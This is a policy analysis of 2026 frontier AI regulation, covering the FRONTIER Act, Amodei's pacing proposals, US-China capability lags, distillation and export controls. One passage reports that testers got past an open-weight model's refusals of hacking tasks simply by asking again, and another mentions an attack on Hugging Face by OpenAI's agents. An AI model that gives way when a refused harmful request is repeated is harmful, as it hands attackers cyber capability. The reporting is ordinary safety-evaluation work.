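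Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives in July. It requires every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and regularly report to the government on risks from models it uses internally. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer becomes "very large" and must also give a licensed evaluator continuing access to its records, systems and staff.

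This version of the bill is unlikely to become law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and wants to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, so she would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both houses, but a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican is president.

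### Who falls inside and who escapes

Applied to nine developers, the rules separate the big American companies from everyone else.

| Developer | EU stricter tier | Large developer in California and New York | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes, for models offered there | Yes | Very large | Signed |
| Mistral | If a model passes 10²⁵ | If a model passes 10²⁶ and revenue exceeds $500m | If a model passes 10²⁶; tier depends on revenue and spending | Did not sign |
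| DeepSeek, Moonshot | If a model offered there passes 10²⁵ | Same two tests as Mistral | Same tests as Mistral, if in American commerce | Did not sign |
| Xiaomi | If a model offered there passes 10²⁵ | If a model passes 10²⁶ | If a model passes 10²⁶; tier depends on AI spending | Did not sign |

The entries for the American companies involve some inference, because developers seldom publish how much computing power their best models used. But companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI have almost certainly passed a threshold that costs around $140 million to reach. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, was the sixth company to sign the accord.

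For the other four, the answer depends on uncertain figures. Xiaomi easily passes every revenue test because it sells phones and cars, so only the computing test could keep it out of the large tier in California and New York. For Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, revenue could matter too.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion parameters active at a time, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. R1 still came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, which shows that a fast follower can approach the frontier while staying below both thresholds. DeepSeek's newer models may have used far more computing power.

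The European Commission can place a model in the stricter tier because of its capabilities, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with fewer operations than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

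A revenue test can also miss a well-funded company. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that it values at $32 billion. Its founders planned to release no product before building superintelligence. A company with such a plan could spend billions and still fall outside the "large" tier because its revenue was below $50 million. The federal spending test covers some companies that California's revenue test would miss, such as one with $300 million in annual sales and $2 billion in AI spending.

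Where a developer is based affects enforcement more than coverage. A Chinese company whose model Americans use may be in "foreign commerce" and so have to comply with the bill, but the government would struggle to collect fines from a company with no American assets. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

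A company can avoid the accord entirely by refusing to sign it. Refusing matters less in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act binds both companies.

### Disclosure rules and limits on risk

California and New York mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it largely decides how much risk to accept. Two companies with very different risk tolerances can both comply, one by promising months of tests and the other a week. The accord also leaves companies a lot of choice. It provides for outside auditors but doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'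 Safety Accord*, describes internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary.

Disclosure can still help developers that would be careful if they trusted their rivals to be careful too. If the regulator shared enough of what it learned from quarterly reports on internal models, these developers could find out sooner when a rival speeds up, which pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model may require. The reports would not hold back a developer that wanted to race whatever its rivals did.

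The EU comes closer to limiting risk, because developers in its stricter tier must reduce serious risks and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. The law sets no numerical limit, so how far developers must reduce these risks depends largely on what the Commission accepts.

Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows more risk when the expected benefits are larger. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $500 billion. A model with that risk would pass if its expected benefits were $1 trillion but fail if they were $100 billion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill does not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any set level.

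Its emergency orders are a firmer limit. According to Trahan's summary, the Secretary could restrict development and internal use as well as release, for 45 days after a preliminary finding or 90 days after a final one. A final order could be renewed after a fresh finding. But the danger must be imminent, so this power would not force a reckless developer to take ordinary precautions that its rivals take.

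A very large developer would also choose its own evaluator, as New York's drivers choose their own garage. The bill includes some protection against lenient evaluators. They would need a licence, would have to be independent of the industry, and could lose the licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. They would also send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. In June, Anthropic proposed going further, with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

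To deter a developer, a penalty has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rule. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI, with annual revenue of $70 billion, takes in that much in less than eight minutes. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would add up to $365 million over a year, or about 0.5 percent of that revenue, compared with 3 percent for Europe's maximum fine. The bill also lets the government seek a court injunction, which could matter more to a rich company than the fine.

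Somebody must also be willing to enforce the law. The federal Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far when he worries that, because the bill overrides the states, nobody else could act if the Under Secretary had no interest in enforcement. But the Under Secretary would write the procedures for opting in, and must also issue the rules on which many of the duties depend.

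### Amodei's proposals

On November 30, Dario Amodei proposed rules that would limit risk more directly. He argued that compliance must be compulsory because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His proposals would cover only frontier companies and have five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
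- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
- A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
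- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until their safety measures had improved to match.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei describes the wait as a "control rod" that would stop the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control. The wait would give people time to study a model before using it to develop the next one. The rule might need to restrict customers as well as developers. If a company could release a new model during the wait, a start-up outside the rules might use it for research its developer was not allowed to do.

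He prefers capability thresholds, which would address the problem that R1 illustrates, to limits on computing power. But he proposes no figures and would leave them to an agency such as CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. He also does not define a frontier company precisely, so it is still unclear whether Mistral or Xiaomi would be one.

Amodei wants Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. A company that complied could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness, Mowshowitz reports. Keeping that liability would give developers a reason to take precautions regulators had not thought of. It would give them less reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

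Amodei relies mainly on restricting China's access to chips and data centers, though he also hopes for narrow agreements. According to The Indian Express, he said in September that these could start with a ban on AI help with biological weapons and might later include a shared limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. Other policies would therefore have to supplement his domestic law to reach the foreign developers most likely to be outside it.

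Anthropic's earlier lobbying makes its position harder to interpret. In September, a draft bill it had sent to some congressional offices leaked. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and federal law would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz considered the terms too weak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. The text Anthropic is willing to accept in a negotiation would be better evidence of what it wants than the proposals in an essay.

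Some lawmakers want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders. A ban would set the same limit for every developer it covered, but it would depend just as heavily as weaker rules do on covering them all.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

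Amodei's critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules it can afford to follow but its challengers can't. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club" behind them, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

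The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a response to Amodei's September essay, argues that frontier companies spend enormous sums because they fear being overtaken. If they could agree to slow down, they could all cut that spending and keep their positions. The article compares this to a plan by Gerard Swope, president of General Electric during the Depression, for trade associations that would keep prices high. It also notes that published railway rates once helped cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts. Outside evaluators could similarly help AI companies check that no rival was breaking an agreement to slow down.

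The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer that it leaves small firms alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. The thresholds support him, since a start-up has no duties under the bill until it trains a model that costs about $140 million, and needs no annual audit until it has also spent $1 billion. By then an audit should be a small expense. The heaviest duties therefore fall on large companies, which critics say the law would protect.

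This reply works better against the paperwork charge than the cartel charge, because exempting start-ups from audits does not stop the leaders from using a safety agreement to reduce competition among themselves. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, which could become a cover for collusion depending on what it let companies discuss. A speed limit set by a regulator carries less of this risk, because the companies would not negotiate it with one another. The 60 to 90 day wait would also hold back the leaders more than an entrant whose models did not advance the frontier.

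Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel for a single national standard because differences between state laws can burden smaller companies too (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to stopping states from regulating for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that an earlier federal draft, from June, could have overridden all three state frontier laws. If federal law instead set a minimum and states kept stricter laws, a developer selling nationwide would in practice have to meet the strictest of them.

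Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. They cannot recall downloaded copies, so they cannot follow some safety rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would require covered companies to be able to shut their models down, but Mowshowitz notes that it leaves out open-weight models. That spares their developers a duty they could not meet, but it also exempts the models that are hardest to stop. Mowshowitz argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model.

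Raising the thresholds at which the rules apply spares more entrants the cost of compliance, but it leaves more developers free to take risks that their larger rivals are not allowed to take. A small company with a weak model poses little danger either way. The difficult case is a company that spends less than the threshold but has a model nearly as capable as the leaders'.

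## Whether slowing the leaders slows the followers

A law that slows OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives developers it doesn't cover a chance to catch up. How soon they could catch up depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from copying the leaders. Most of the debate concerns Chinese companies. Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models, so estimates of the lag for Chinese models and for open-weight models largely describe the same developers.

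### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones on its general capabilities index and, in a separate analysis, Chinese models with American ones. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, adds a later estimate for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, combines 17 benchmarks.

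| Estimate | Followers | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, long-run average | Chinese models | General index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
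| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models | Overall lead | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If its best-estimate score must be higher than the leading model's, the lag grows to six months.

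AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not itself among the best at hacking, so the overall range of 4 to 7 months understates how far it trails. AISI has fewer of these long simulations and considers them weaker evidence.

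The estimates show different trends. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the followers have gained ground. The LessWrong analysis finds that the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both could be right, because AISI tested only hacking.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Followers do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because they train with the public ones in mind. Leaders also withhold some of their best models for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag to account for this delay, because Epoch dates models by their public release.

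Other biases exaggerate the lag. Researchers who want to keep their test questions secret often run Chinese models on third-party servers, where faults can lower the scores. Benchmark organizations also tend to test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck.

All the measured lags are backward-looking, giving the age of the closed model that a follower matches today. A regulator needs to know how long the follower will take to match today's leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) describes this as the forward-looking gap, and estimating it requires a forecast. The backward- and forward-looking gaps can differ greatly after a sudden advance by the leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but scored 51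 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. AISI likewise cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April.

### What followers get from the leaders

The best-documented channel is distillation, in which a developer prompts a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026). ChinaTalk reports that by September Anthropic was describing an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges.

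These are one company's accusations against its competitors. But *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) identifies Chinese academic and industry papers that explain how to distill leading models, including how to do so without the developers' consent.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much the followers gained. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has tried to estimate the gain by comparing computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this should put them 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months.

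80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison works if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, and a quadrupling is worth 6.5 months. The estimate depends on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1.

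ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months in total, because they also save money by waiting. For example, sellers of specialized training data often charge the leaders a high price, then offer the same data more widely and cheaply some months later. Followers can also read published research and learn which ways of using computing power have already worked.

Hiring seems to matter less than some prominent cases suggest. The heads of Moonshot and of AI research at Tencent both returned to China from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. A count of researchers may still understate the effect of hiring, since one person can bring an important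 idea to a new employer.

A follower also benefits from knowing that something is possible, because it can then invest heavily without fearing a dead end. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, in some cases with several times less computing power. Epoch doubts that these effects are large enough to close the gap.

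Stealing the weights would help a follower most, because it would have the finished model immediately. A leader that rushes and neglects security could therefore lose its lead faster than one that takes time to protect its model, as Anthropic says it is doing during its six-week delay.

Followers also do much of their own development. They train their own models, and American companies have adopted several of their techniques, as mtslive acknowledges in *America First*. Their models can improve at programming without a teacher model, because a computer can check code by running it. China's talent, energy and data also rival America's, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

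The followers lack chips. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* puts the computing power of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

### How long a lead would last

An example shows how much depends on whether followers slow down too. The formula and the numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the sources. Suppose the leaders are L days ahead, a rule delays each new generation of their models by d days, and a share c of that delay also reaches the followers. After n generations, the lead is

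L − n·d·(1 − c)

With a lead of 120 days and a delay of 60 days per generation, the results are:

| Share of the delay passed on (c) | Lead after two generations | Lead after four generations | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Followers ahead | 2 generations |
| 0.5 | 60 days | None | 4 generations |
| 0.75 | 90 days | 60 days | 8 generations |
| 1 | 120 days | 120 days | Never |

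The formula treats c as constant, but c should rise as followers catch up, because they then have less to copy. A leader that slows down could therefore lose its lead without falling far behind. A follower with fewer chips would have to make new advances itself to pull ahead.

Nobody has measured c. In an essay, mtslive argues that it could be high enough for the United States to slow AI everywhere by slowing its own companies, but admits that the evidence is thin. The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough estimate of c in the extreme case where the leaders stop completely. If Chinese companies are 6.5 months behind, they would catch up in 6.5 months at their present speed, and c would be 0. If they got no more help and had to rely on their own computing power, they would need about 13 months, and c would be 0.5. The true value is probably in between, because they could keep learning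 from existing American models for a while. In the example, the lead would then last between two and four generations.

The leader may also lose less time than the rule makes it wait. A 60-day wait before a new model can help with research might set the leader back only 10 to 30 days, depending on how much the model speeds up researchers. A 120-day lead would then last four to 12 model generations even if followers did not slow at all. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei likewise expects smaller experiments to make up for "some (but far from all)" of Anthropic's delay.

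Laws that mostly require disclosure, such as California's and New York's, should cause much less delay than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued this in 2025.

The kind of slowdown also matters. In ChinaTalk's view, limiting the leaders' computing power, or their use of AI in research, would erase much of their lead but probably not all. If doubling computing power puts a developer about three months ahead, a rule that halved the leaders' computing power would set them back by up to three months.

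If leaders had to hold finished models back for longer, they might keep their lead or even widen it, because followers would wait longer for something new to copy. But the leaders' capabilities would keep growing in private, with the same risk of accidents before release. So the kind of slowdown that least weakens a leader's position against its rivals also fails to address some of the worst dangers.

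### Holding back developers outside the rules

Governments can also act on the followers directly, either to lengthen the lead or to make any slowdown by the leaders delay the followers more. Chip export controls are the main example. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if controls put American companies two years ahead, they might be able to spend six months of that on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that governments can control.

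Some evidence suggests that export controls work when governments enforce them. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* tentatively estimates that controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

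Large gaps remain in the US export limits. Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centers, and in 2026 they bought more than a million graphics cards that fell just under the limits. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that the United States also permits some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a 25 percent surcharge, though an official called the quantity trivial.

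ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider evidence against its case for controls. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls, since they weaken its competitors.

A longer lead makes development safer only if the leaders use it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new reasons to worry even when Chinese models are months behind. If she is right, controls could keep lengthening the lead without anyone using it to make development safer.

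Limits on distillation would reduce what followers can copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But resellers on a grey market in China sell access to Claude, and developers can train models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Programming skill is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to reveal its actions.

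These defences will help test the Institute for Progress's estimate. If they work as well as Anthropic says and Chinese models still improve as quickly as before over the next year, distillation must have mattered less than the institute estimated.

The companies have limited legal protection against distillation. Toner notes that it breaches their terms of service, but according to Osmonbekov (2026), existing export controls do not cover it. Amodei wants a ban on industrial-scale distillation. A ban would give American authorities more power over resellers and cloud companies within their reach, but the authorities would struggle to punish a developer in China.

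Companies and governments can also restrict who uses the leaders' models. In 2025 Anthropic barred businesses majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. The American government went further in June 2026 and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Such a broad order also shuts out foreigners who would use the models for defence.

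Market-access conditions require a foreign developer to follow a country's safety rules before it can sell there, which gives it a reason to comply if it wants customers in that country. These conditions have much less force when anyone can download the developer's model for free, as people often do with Chinese models. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face build on a Chinese original, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

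A government could instead regulate the companies that host open-weight models or run them for customers. Hosts could refuse models that had not passed safety tests, and companies that run models could watch for misuse and ban users, as closed developers do. These rules would affect many users because most people don't own enough hardware to run the largest models themselves.

The protection would not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A determined attacker could also find a host in another country.

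Duties on the original release would apply before copies spread. AISI thinks a combination of careful training, safeguards, audits and access rules could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, though none of these guarantees safety. Its own tests show that existing safeguards are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make an open-weight frontier model safe. If so, the only adequate rule would be a ban on releasing such models. Neither a ban nor a milder duty would work against Chinese developers without their government's help.

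That help is hard to get. China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a policy researcher at Trivium China, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a lot of regulation, but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. Beijing also presents bans on distillation as an unfair trading practice. A country that is behind has another reason to refuse, because slowing down equally would keep it in second place.

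Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases, though its handling of COVID-19 suggests it might respond by sharing less with other countries. The two governments were due to begin a dialogue on AI safety in November.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a data center whose use can be fully verified and finding ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. This work would be useful even if the first talks failed, because Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that suspicion alone can keep rivals racing.

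### Using the lag to prepare

Another approach is to assume that followers will reach today's capabilities and to use the months before they do to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. While only the leaders have a capability, they can offer it first to trusted defenders, who can then find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards.

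The same lag can be long enough to prepare for one danger and far too short for another. A few months may be enough to repair important software, but not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals. Defences against biological weapons could take longer still, since they may require new vaccines, stockpiles and monitoring.

The time can also be wasted. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that disputes in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Better AI for defenders would not solve that problem unless software companies also delivered their fixes faster.

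Attackers may also find the followers' models cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with older Claude models. The cheapest model was the least capable, but an attacker who needs many attempts might still prefer it.

Open-weight models help defenders too. An organization can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to a developer, and no developer can withdraw or change it without warning. Some safety research, including work by AISI, requires access to a model's weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

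Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Hugging Face's experience shows that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency, but not that defenders gain more from such models than attackers do. Much of the benefit comes from models without dangerous capabilities, which Amodei calls a public good, and publishing them does little to undermine a slowdown among the leaders. The decision is harder for a model that finds software flaws well enough to be valuable to both sides. A developer could first give it to defenders through a controlled service and publish the weights some months later, but only if the defenders used those months to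 fix the flaws they found.
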